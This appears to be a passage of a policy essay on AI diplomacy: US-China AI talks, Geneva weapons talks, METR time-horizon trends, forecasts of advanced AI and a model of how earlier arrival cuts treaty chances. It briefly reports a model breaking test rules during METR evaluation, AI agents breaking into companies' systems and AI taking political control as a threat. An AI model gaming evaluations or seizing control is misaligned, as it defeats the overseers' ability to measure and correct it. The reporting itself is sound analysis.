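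Switzerland's foreign ministry called the result a significant step forward, because the parties now have a mandate to start drafting. Supporters of a treaty called it an empty agreement. Both had a stake in the result, since a Swiss ambassador chaired the conference and the supporters had spent years working for a ban. The new mandate goes a little further than the one from 2023, which asked only for elements of an instrument. But a later meeting still has to decide whether the instrument will be binding, and Russia and the United States will each have a veto again at that meeting.

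The exact wording may matter less than it seemed to at the time. The chemical weapons negotiators also started with a restricted mandate, and they finished once governments wanted the treaty. Leaving out the word "negotiate" would not stop anyone who was willing to make a deal, but it does show that Russia was unwilling to commit even to trying.

The 98 states could now leave the talks and negotiate their own treaty, as supporters of the landmine ban did in 1996. They could have adopted their proposal under a two-thirds rule like the one at the Oslo landmine conference, since two-thirds of 128 parties is 86. Russia and the United States would probably not join the treaty. Their absence would matter more than it did for the landmine ban, because giving up autonomous weapons brings no local benefit comparable to a cleared minefield.

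The relevance of this record to an agreement on advanced AI depends on what that agreement would restrict. Autonomous weapons are already useful in war, so armies that have them gain an advantage by keeping them. If governments believed that a certain kind of AI could escape everyone's control, even the strongest country would have a reason to forbid it. A few leading states could also reach an agreement among themselves without going through a forum of 128 parties. But the most capable AI systems have far more uses than a weapon does, so the states that lead in building them would have more to give up.

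### The United States and China

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 that their governments would hold talks on AI. Officials met in Geneva six months later, in May 2024, but did not hold another round before Biden left office. In November 2024 the two presidents affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published this commitment, which was not legally binding.

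AI returned to the agenda in 2026 in a series of meetings between Trump and Xi, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. Just before the September summit, trade officials held the first dialogue on AI within the two countries' economic talks, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026).

The U.S. and Chinese leaders finished their Washington summit on 25 September. That night, the White House announced that the two countries would hold a regular dialogue on AI and open a communication channel for serious incidents, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The announcement followed a summer in which AI agents had broken into outside companies' systems, though the timing alone does not prove that the incidents caused it.

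Each government published its own version, and ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows the two side by side. The American version refers to "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI, and schedules the next exchange "by November". The Chinese version uses "AI" and "in November". These differences are harmless in themselves, but the parties to a treaty would have to agree even on what to call the technology.

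Under either version, the dialogue has a mandate to exchange views on risks and benefits but not to negotiate. The channel is a more practical commitment, and some people have compared it to the hotline between Washington and Moscow, though that hotline had a much firmer basis. In June 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a memorandum that specified the cable route and the equipment, and the line was working about ten weeks later. *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 17 November 2026) reported that, more than seven weeks after the Washington summit, public statements still did not specify who would staff the AI channel or what would happen after an alert. Berkowitz had already noted in September that it was unclear which incidents would count.

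US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the preparations, wants the dialogue to cover more than emergencies. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. This could help prepare for verification, because inspectors can confirm a test result only if both governments accept the test. According to the same source, Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails for fear of losing the American lead.

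The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards, Bessent said they had agreed that a human should be involved in any major military action, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That would extend the 2024 commitment well beyond nuclear weapons. But Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) does not mention a military agreement. It reports that Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety and said that AI must always remain under human control. Trump said both leaders thought guardrails were good, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). It is unclear whether the November round of the AI dialogue took place.

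Without a shared text, it is hard to say what either country has promised. Even if Bessent's version is accurate, the leaders did not define a major military action or provide for any checks. Within two days of the Shenzhen meeting, the United States was resisting a mandate for binding rules on autonomous weapons in Geneva. A government can support human control in principle and still refuse a treaty about it, but together the two positions suggest that the United States prefers promises it can interpret for itself.

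Trump and Xi made a further declaration in Shenzhen with Russia's President Putin. It promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable, and Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with it. Charles Schumer, who leads the Democrats in the US Senate, called the three-way summit "a historic embarrassment". A treaty with China would need Senate votes from both parties, so this hostility makes a political or executive agreement more likely.

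The two governments also suspect each other's motives. When Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower AI development in September, he wrote that this would require cooperation with China, but that the United States should keep restricting China's access to advanced chips. China's foreign ministry responded by warning of "fearmongering", according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). American officials accuse China of extracting capabilities from American models. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened the chip restrictions again and targeted Chinese customers who rent computing power abroad.

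Handling AI within the trade talks adds another risk. The trade truce between the two countries runs only until 10 January 2027, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). If it collapses, the AI dialogue could too, much as the dispute over missile defence held up START I. Linking AI to trade can also help, since officials who already meet regularly can add AI to their agenda without waiting for a new forum.

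Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University told the Associated Press that a formal agreement "may be near impossible", but that the leaders only needed to create political space by acknowledging that AI poses risks to both countries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). In the same report, Wang Zichen, of a think tank in Beijing, thought the September meeting's emphasis on working-level contacts could make the relationship more durable. The talks have met Sacks's modest standard, but they have not yet produced anything that would slow or restrict AI development in either country.

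### Britain's plan for the G20

The newest proposal comes from Britain, which holds the 2027 presidency of the G20 group of major economies. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always remain in control of AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Britain will seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

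The G20 includes the United States, China, Russia, India and the European Union, and its leaders meet every year, so Britain does not have to create a forum or persuade the main powers to attend. Xi has endorsed human control of AI in general terms, and Bessent has endorsed it for military decisions. Independent checks will be harder to agree on, because a government might have to let outsiders examine its companies' most valuable systems.

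The G20 works by consensus and issues only political declarations, but the compact could still be useful as a mandate for further work. For example, if the leaders asked a technical group to define which incidents to report, the United States and China could use that definition for their own channel. A general statement that humans should stay in control would add little to what governments have already said.

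### Slow or quick?

This record can be seen as slow. Three years after Bletchley, no government has accepted a binding limit on how capable AI may become. Ministers never proposed the thresholds they had hoped to propose after Seoul, and the United States, which signed the Council of Europe convention, now rejects global rules. After 13 years of talks on autonomous weapons, governments have a weaker mandate than the chemical weapons negotiators had four years after forming their first working group.

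AI diplomacy looks much quicker than talks on earlier treaties did at the same stage. The SALT talks opened almost six years after the first American proposal, while American and Chinese officials met to discuss AI within six months of the first AI summit. The UN appointed its scientific panel on AI 17 months after promising one, and the Council of Europe finished an AI treaty in about two years.

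International talks on AI appear to have moved quickly partly because they are measured from 2023. In 2019, 42 countries had already adopted principles on AI through the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, and the G20 endorsed similar ones a month later. The weapons talks were then in their sixth year. Diplomats had therefore been working on AI for years before the Bletchley summit put the risks of the most advanced systems on the agenda.

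How long these talks take has depended more on what governments were asked to give up than on when the talks began. Governments took five months to agree on a declaration that imposes no duties, and 25 months to agree on a treaty that leaves out defence and lets them choose how to deal with private companies. After 13 years, they have still not agreed to negotiate a ban on weapons that some of them want to use. A limit on advanced AI would require the leading states to give up more than the declaration or the treaty did, so those two agreements are weak evidence that such a limit could come quickly.

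### Decisions scheduled from 2027 on

Trump and Xi are due to meet once more in 2026, at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. None of the later dates is a deadline for a binding limit on AI:

- 10 January 2027: the trade truce between the United States and China ends unless they extend it.
- 2027: Switzerland hosts the next AI summit in Geneva.
- 2027: governments meet in New York for the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance.
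- 2027: G20 members decide whether to adopt the Manchester Compact under Britain's presidency.
- Between September 2027 and September 2028: the UN General Assembly reviews the Global Digital Compact, which gave rise to the panel and the Dialogue.
- Early 2029: the three-year terms of the UN panel's first members end.
- 2031: the next review conference on conventional weapons is due, if the parties keep to their five-year rhythm. They could adopt an instrument on autonomous weapons at an earlier meeting.

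## How much does AI change while diplomats negotiate?

AI summits have come six to twelve months apart, an average trade deal takes about 28 months, and an ambitious treaty can easily take four years. Estimating how much AI changes over these periods requires a measure of its progress. The best-known measure comes from METR, a research non-profit that tests what AI systems can do.

### METR's time horizon

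METR pays skilled professionals to carry out tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. It then gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. To find it, METR fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^s)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours, h is the time horizon, and s measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

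According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the longest horizon METR had published for this set of tasks by October 2026 was about 17.4 hours, for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The model's 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds four times out of five, was only 3.1 hours. These two figures imply that s is about 0.8, so the model should complete 91% of one-hour tasks and 36% of 35-hour tasks.

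The horizon measures how hard a task is, and an AI agent usually finishes much faster than a person would. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also notes that the people it timed were new to each task, so a two-hour task is one that a new employee could do in two hours. Someone who already knows the project might need less time.

Metavert gives METR's estimate that the horizon has doubled about every 129 days since 2023, with a 95% range of 104 to 158 days. METR (2026) recalls its original estimate of about seven months, for 2019 to 2025. At these rates, the horizon would grow as follows:

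| Interval | Doublings at 129 days | Growth at 129 days (range) | Growth at 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year between summits | 2.8 | 7 times (5 to 11) | 3 times |
| 28-month trade negotiation | 6.6 | 97 times (42 to 290) | 16 times |
| Four-year treaty | 11.3 | 2,600 times (610 to 17,000) | 116 times |

If 17.4 hours doubled every 129 days, it would grow to about three working weeks after one year and most of a working year after 28 months. After four years it would reach 45,000 hours, or more than 20 years of one person's work.

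The last figure can't be taken literally, because METR could not time people on 20-year tasks and already struggles with much shorter ones. Only 5 of the 228 tasks in the set take people 16 hours or more. Of the 31 tasks that take at least 8 hours, METR had timed people on only 5 and estimated the rest. The 95% range for Mythos Preview ran from 8.5 to 55 hours, and METR calls any figure above 16 hours unreliable.

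Cheating adds to the problem. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model broke the rules on some tasks. Its horizon was about 11 hours if those runs counted as failures, 71 hours if METR left them out, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust.

Equal proportional increases in the length of tasks AI can do may not represent equal progress either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data and found that 2-minute tasks are almost as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best models made most of the easier increase in 2024, which may make the recent doubling time look shorter than it otherwise would.

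Errors in the human timings affect the doubling time less than they affect the horizons. In ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3. At 129 days per doubling, an error of that size would move the date at which AI reaches a given horizon by about five months. An error in the doubling time matters more over a long period. In the table, going from seven months to 129 days changes the four-year result by a factor of more than 20.

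Even one-year forecasts have gone wrong. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be above 15 hours. Within two months METR had measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) called the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

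In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). They found that some abilities were still growing exponentially, but that models were weaker at tasks that need judgement.

### What changed during recent talks

Two dated test results show the change without extrapolation. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), by Phan and colleagues, introduced a set of very difficult questions from many academic fields. The best model in that paper answered 8% of the full set correctly. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2% with access to tools, which may explain part of the gain. The two results are 22 months apart, which is less time than the Council of Europe took to write its AI convention.

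Hacking ability has changed faster. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, builds simulated company networks for AI agents to attack. In April 2026 a model beat the institute's small, weakly defended network for the first time. On 1 December, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, the institute reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest network in every completed run. Testers had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models some extra access. Still, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never broken into that network. In the same eight months, the United States and China agreed to open a channel for AI incidents, but did not publicly settle which incidents it would cover.

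AI may also be speeding up its own development. METR spent 11 weeks examining research at Anthropic and estimated that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the tests, and it fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Outsiders cannot fully check it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*).

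METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the current speed-up. The blogger nostalgebraist suggests in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread opened in 2024, that Anthropic may instead have had the same one-time jump that OpenAI had a year earlier. OpenAI's progress doubled in pace in 2024, when it began training models to reason step by step. Epoch AI, a research group, also links an earlier acceleration to reasoning models. METR's findings partly fit this explanation, since it thinks factors other than AI assistance mattered more in late 2025. If the jump was a one-off, progress would stay fast but would not keep getting faster.

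A similar dispute concerns pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers measure its prediction errors as "loss". In November OpenAI published the loss for 13 of its models, tested on its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that loss had fallen by 0.022 a year up to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year since February, about seven times as fast.

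But OpenAI may have been catching up. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of ordinary research at once. If so, the slow period was unusually slow and the fast one will not last. Data from one company cannot settle the question, and even a lasting sevenfold change in loss would not make models seven times as useful.

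### When advanced AI might arrive

Public forecasts of advanced AI often refer to different levels of capability. OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it aimed to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. This is a target rather than a neutral forecast, and OpenAI benefits if investors believe it. But OpenAI also said it had met an earlier goal of building an automated "research intern".

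The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In it, AI takes over coding in early 2027 and becomes superintelligent, meaning far better than the best people at almost all intellectual work, by the end of that year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the speed-up at Anthropic came several months earlier than the scenario had it. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI keeps building better AI.)

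In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculated that superintelligence could come within a year if the acceleration compounds. She called this a naive extrapolation, so it would be wrong to treat it as her forecast.

Thomas Kwa forecasts slower progress. According to METR's *Notes*, his February 2026 model predicts that AI will do 99% of AI research and development in about 2032. He built it by reducing the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to eight parameters.

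| Source | Published | Level | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* scenario | April 2025 | Superintelligence | End of 2027 |
| Cotra, naive extrapolation | November 2026 | Superintelligence | By November 2027 |
| OpenAI, target | September 2026 | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 |
| Kwa's model, in METR's *Notes* | February 2026 | 99% of AI research and development automated | About 2032 |

The different levels explain only part of the difference in dates, since the highest level has the earliest dates. Most of the disagreement is probably about whether faster research leads to still faster research. If the pace rose once and then stayed constant, a level six years away at the old pace would take about five and a half years at 1.1 times that pace, the low end of METR's range for Anthropic, and three years at twice that pace.

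If the pace starts at twice the old one and then doubles every d years, the time needed, T, satisfies

2d × (2^(T/d) − 1) / ln 2 = 6

If the pace doubles every year, T is about 1.6 years, and if it doubles every six months, T is 1.2 years. Starting from the same present pace, reaching the same level can therefore take anywhere from one to three years, depending on how the pace changes.

Compounding could stop if researchers run short of computing power, or if AI remains poor at choosing what to investigate. METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year, but that is weak evidence about the years after. Kwa's model also predates the findings on Anthropic, and a forecaster who has seen them might choose an earlier date.

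If talks opened in December 2026, a 28-month negotiation would end in April 2029, about a year after OpenAI's target but well before Kwa's date. Even a treaty that took four years would be finished before 2032.

### How a draft goes out of date

AI can change enough during negotiations that the text needs new rules, as happened with the European Union's AI Act. When the European Commission proposed the law in April 2021, the draft had no specific rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the negotiators had to add such rules to a text that was already well advanced. They reached a political agreement in December 2023, 32 months after the proposal.

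The agreement included a fixed threshold. The law presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk", which brings extra duties, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations (individual calculations). A year later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that used far less. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes training on 14.8 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, with 37 billion of the model's parameters active for each one. A common rule of thumb counts six operations per active parameter per token:

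6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

That is a third of the threshold, yet DeepSeek reported that the model performed about as well on many tests as GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models. The extra duties did not apply to any model until August 2025.

The threshold still covers the largest models, and the law lets the Commission change the number or designate a smaller model as a systemic risk. But each year developers learn to do more with the same computing power, so models below a fixed threshold become more capable. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Ho and colleagues, estimated that between 2012 and 2023 the computing power needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, it would halve 3.5 times during a 28-month negotiation. If the first draft set a limit of 10²⁵ operations, by the time of signature that limit would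 allow a model as capable as one that needed about 11 times as much computing power when the talks began. Diplomats could set a lower limit to allow for this, but they would have to guess the rate of progress.

Rules could instead refer to a model's abilities, but tests of those abilities also become outdated. In January 2026 METR introduced a larger set of tasks, with more than twice as many long ones as before. By May it warned that the set could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. If negotiators had started in January with a limit of 20 hours, they would have needed a new test by May.

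OpenAI's leaders have suggested basing limits partly on pretraining loss, which can keep falling without reaching a maximum score. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, objects in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. It doesn't measure the effects of reinforcement learning, a later stage in which models practise tasks and learn from the results. A company could stay within the limit in pretraining and add abilities afterwards, and Kaplan expects that a limit on loss would push developers to do this. If they did so while governments were still negotiating, the treaty could already be weak when it took effect.

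### Whether tests exaggerate the pace

These numbers may not apply outside the tests. METR's tasks come with clear instructions and a computer can usually check the answer, while most jobs involve other people and goals that are harder to define. In one METR study of coding tests, maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that had passed the automatic checks.

METR's November update adds to this doubt. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A more basic problem, according to Lewis's *General capability* (2026), is that no existing scale of AI ability has equal steps, as a thermometer does, so a steep line on a chart cannot show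 how quickly ability is growing.

These are good reasons to think that real-world ability is lower than the tests suggest, but weaker reasons to think it grows slowly. OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) that its agents completed 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. This suggests a real-world horizon of about three hours, far below the 17.4 hours METR measured for Mythos Preview on cleaner tasks. But in March the figure was only 23%. If success falls with task length about as steeply as it does in METR's tests, a rise from 23% to 46% in seven months means the horizon doubled every three to five months. That is close to METR's estimate of the doubling time, although some of the rise may have come from employees changing which tasks they handed over.

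Models' judgement has improved too. Newsroom America reports that METR rated the newest models' evaluation designs "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Real-world ability could therefore trail the tests by a year or more and still rise at a similar rate. A fixed delay would give diplomats extra time once, but AI would still change just as much during each later year of talks.

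The length of the delay depends on the danger an agreement addresses. An agreement on jobs could move as slowly as firms reorganise their work. Hacking leaves much less time, because an attacker needs no employer's approval and can try again after a failure. AI agents had already broken into real companies' systems by the summer of 2026. The delay may be longer for biological weapons, because somebody still has to obtain materials and do the laboratory work.

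## What would be lost if advanced AI arrived some months earlier?

An earlier arrival leaves governments less time to finish an agreement. How much is lost depends on how long the agreement would have taken. In 2023 Oliver Guest, a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, forecast this in enough detail to use in calculations.

### Guest's forecast

Guest had in mind an agreement in which the United States and China would ban large training runs likely to produce powerful but misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend. Chips would log their activity, inspectors would visit data centres, and members would stop exporting AI chips to countries outside the agreement.

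He thought governments would not accept anything so drastic until they were much more worried about AI. He therefore starts counting from what he called a risk awareness moment, the point after which concern about extreme AI risk makes extreme measures possible, though not inevitable. He preferred this term to the more common "warning shot" because it leaves open whether the concern comes from one accident or builds up gradually.

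To estimate the time from that moment to a signed agreement, Guest began with five reference classes, or sets of past cases, and gave each a weight:

| Reference class | Weight | Mean time in years |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic nuclear arms agreements between Washington and Moscow | 10% | 3.4 |
| First agreements to cover key categories of nuclear weapons | 20% | 3.9 |
| Nuclear safeguards agreements between richer countries and the IAEA | 20% | 9.4 |
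| Multilateral agreements since 1945 | 20% | 2.9 |
| Multilateral security agreements since 1945 that a great power proposed | 30% | 3.2 |

The weighted average is about 4.5 years:

0.1 × 3.4 + 0.2 × 3.9 + 0.2 × 9.4 + 0.2 × 2.9 + 0.3 × 3.2 ≈ 4.5

The safeguards agreements account for 1.9 of those years, and they are probably the worst match. Guest counted from the day a country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty to the day its inspection agreement took effect, so the 9.4 years include ratification and any time when nobody was negotiating. Without these agreements, the average falls to about 3.3 years (2.66 ÷ 0.8, because the other weights add up to 80%). Keeping them still makes some sense because an AI agreement would also need inspections and would have to take effect after signature.

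The other classes also have weaknesses. The last class is a subset of the one above it. Both come from Simonelli's data, which therefore have half the total weight, and both measure time from the first written proposal rather than from the start of talks. None of the five classes includes talks that failed.

Guest's final estimate was four years, with a 90% interval of two to eight. He expected fear of a catastrophe to make leaders hurry more than earlier negotiators had. But he thought they might wait until they knew which precautions worked best.

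The four years apply only if the two countries negotiate seriously, and Guest put the chance of that at about 40%. His estimate assumes that officials and the public in both countries are already alarmed and that advocates campaign hard for the agreement. He multiplied a 60% chance that the United States and its allies would agree informally on what they wanted from China by a 70% chance that serious talks with China would follow. Both numbers were personal judgements, because he found no good data on how often proposed agreements come about.

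The 40% figure probably overstates the chance of getting a treaty. Guest assumed that serious talks would eventually succeed if they had enough time before advanced AI arrived, but half of the alliance negotiations in Poast's data failed.

### What has happened since

Guest did not estimate whether four years would be soon enough, but a follow-up study put the chance that there would be enough time at 40% or more. Its author considered three developments that could make the agreement useless: AI that no longer needs large numbers of chips, AI that takes political control, and an economy so dependent on AI that restricting it would do serious damage. The author thought the last might happen about two years before "transformative AI", defined as AI that could raise world economic growth from 2 or 3% a year to more than 20%.

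The 40% was an overall judgement, and the arrival dates behind it now look late. The study used a review of forecasts with a median of 2045 for transformative AI, while the more recent forecasts of advanced AI described above range from 2027 to about 2032. The forecasts refer to different levels of AI capability, but that probably doesn't explain a gap of more than a decade. On the other hand, the author first guessed that alarmed governments would need only one or two years to negotiate, then deferred to Guest's estimate of four.

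The same study put the chance that American officials were already having a risk awareness moment in 2023 at 44%, and the chance for Chinese officials at slightly above 50%. If they were, Guest's central estimate would put a signed agreement in 2027, yet the two governments have not started negotiating one. Perhaps the moment had not come, or serious talks did not follow it, which Guest considered more likely than not. His forecast may also have been too optimistic. One case is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

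It is hard to tell whether the moment has come. After the Shenzhen summit, BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that Trump and Xi had agreed to establish minimum guardrails for AI safety. Trump said they had discussed superintelligence, but did not say what the word meant. A week earlier, Bessent had said that the two countries would keep competing over AI while working together to reduce risks and avoid misunderstandings, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). None of this amounts to the extreme measures in Guest's definition, although it requires only that such measures be possible.

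Outside government, the proposals have become more detailed. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in California, have proposed an agreement much like the one Guest imagined. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research, but let people keep using today's safe systems. Having a detailed proposal ready could save drafting time once governments want an agreement.

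### How much a few months matter

The following calculation uses Guest's forecast and is an illustration, not a prediction. It assumes that the risk awareness moment is happening now, in December 2026, and that an agreement counts as in time if the parties sign it before advanced AI arrives.

Guest imagined his forecast as a roughly lognormal distribution, which has a long tail because a few negotiations take far longer than the rest. Its median is four years. Two years is half of that and eight years is double, so the spread is

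σ = ln 2 / 1.645 ≈ 0.42

The 1.645 is the number of standard deviations from the middle that leaves 5% of cases on each side. If AI arrives A years from now, the chance that the parties sign first is

P(A) = Φ(ln(A/4) / σ)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. If AI arrives six months earlier, the chance falls from P(A) to P(A − 0.5).

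| Years until AI arrives | Chance of signature first | If AI comes 3 months earlier | If AI comes 6 months earlier | Loss from 6 months, allowing for a 40% chance of serious talks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5% | 2% | 1% | 1.6 points |
| 3 | 25% | 19% | 13% | 4.6 points |
| 4 | 50% | 44% | 38% | 5.0 points |
| 5 | 70% | 66% | 61% | 3.7 points |
| 6 | 83% | 81% | 78% | 2.3 points |
| 8 | 95% | 94% | 93% | 0.7 points |

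For example, if AI is four years away, the overall chance of an agreement in time is 20% (0.4 × 50%). That chance falls to about 17.6% if AI arrives three months earlier, and to 15% if it arrives six months earlier.

The loss is largest for arrival dates in the middle of the range because an earlier arrival prevents an agreement only if the parties would have signed it during the lost months. If AI is two years away, very few negotiations would finish in the last six months before it arrives, and if it is eight years away, most would have finished long before then. In this distribution, a signature is most likely about 3.3 years from now. Losing six months reduces the chance of an agreement most when AI is due in about 3.6 years, by 13 points before allowing for the chance of talks.

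The proportional loss is greatest when time is short. An arrival six months earlier would cut the chance of reaching an agreement in time by four fifths if advanced AI is two years away, but by only a quarter if it is four years away.

Nobody knows when advanced AI will arrive, so a fairer estimate averages over several possible dates. Suppose it is equally likely to arrive in one year or in five and a half years, which are close to the earliest and latest of the recent forecasts. If it arrives in one year, the chance that a treaty is signed first is below 0.1%, so an earlier arrival could reduce that chance by almost nothing. If it arrives in five and a half years, losing six months reduces the chance by about 7 percentage points. The average loss is nearly 4 points, or 1.5 after allowing for the chance of serious talks. People who accept the earliest forecasts should therefore worry less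 about losing a few months of treaty talks than about the lack of anything faster than a treaty.

The result also depends on the pace of diplomacy. If the median negotiation takes two years, with the same relative spread, losing six months would reduce the chance of an agreement in time from 50% to 25% when AI is two years away, but only from 95% to 91% when it is four years away. Faster negotiators would have a better chance at every date, but losing a month could reduce their chance by more, because a month is a larger share of the time they need.

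A signed agreement also has to start working. Guest thought there was a 70% chance that it would be in force, or that the parties would mostly be following it, within six months of signature. If an agreement provides no protection for the first six months, it has to be signed six months sooner, so with AI four years away the chance of signing it in time is 38%, even if AI doesn't arrive early. Guest assumed that negotiators would settle the details of verification during the talks, but he had not studied how long verification systems take to build. If they take a year after signature, the chance starts at 25% and falls to 13% if AI arrives six months earlier.

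If the risk awareness moment is still a year away, the parties have one year less to negotiate, so with advanced AI due in four years, the chance that they sign an agreement before it arrives is 25% rather than 50%. But faster AI progress might also bring that moment forward, which this calculation leaves out.

### Meetings and elections

The calculation treats every month as equally useful, but governments make many of their decisions at scheduled meetings. Suppose a treaty can be signed only at a meeting held once a year. If AI arrives six months earlier, governments have an even chance of losing one meeting. If it arrives three months earlier, the chance is one in four. The average loss is about the same as in the original calculation, but in any particular case governments lose either a whole opportunity to sign or nothing.

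What would be lost depends on which months are lost. If advanced AI arrived in January 2030 instead of June, the gap would include none of the AI decisions scheduled so far and probably no G20 summit, since the leaders usually meet late in the year. If it arrived in July 2031 instead of January 2032, the gap would probably include both a G20 summit and the next review conference on conventional weapons.

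Direct talks between leaders are less tied to a calendar. Trump and Xi met in May, September and November 2026, and at that pace they would meet two or three times in six months. None of the three meetings produced a limit on AI, so losing one would not necessarily mean losing an agreement. Leaders can also move dates. In September, Trump and Xi extended their trade truce by two months, according to the Associated Press, and they could similarly bring forward the signing of a nearly finished text.

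Election dates are hard to move. The next US president takes office in January 2029. If advanced AI arrived in late 2028 instead of mid-2029, it would come before a new administration could reconsider the current one's opposition to global rules or abandon an agreement the current one had made. Either way, a shift of a few months across January 2029 could change much more than an equal shift a year earlier.

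### What one company can change

All these figures assume a change in the date when advanced AI first arrives, whichever developer builds it. When a single company speeds up or slows down, that date usually moves by less than the company's own schedule does. If the leading developer slows down by six weeks and a rival is two weeks behind, advanced AI arrives only two weeks later. If a developer that trails by six months closes two months of that gap, the arrival date doesn't change unless the leader speeds up in response or learns something from the rival's work.

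Delaying one stage of a company's work also has less effect than stopping all of it. On 30 November 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, while the company's research continues. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

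If advanced AI were four years away, three extra days would raise the chance of signing an agreement in time by 0.2 percentage points, or by less than 0.1 after allowing for the chance that serious talks never happen. By the same reasoning, a company that brings one training run forward by six weeks takes less than six weeks away from diplomacy.

A rule that applies to every new model has a larger effect. Amodei has proposed a waiting period, during which a company could not use a much more capable model to help develop later ones. Anthropic will try this with 14 days, and Amodei suggests that the law should start with 60 to 90. Lifland reports these median delays from the AI Futures Project's model:

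| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, kept up while AI progress accelerates | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

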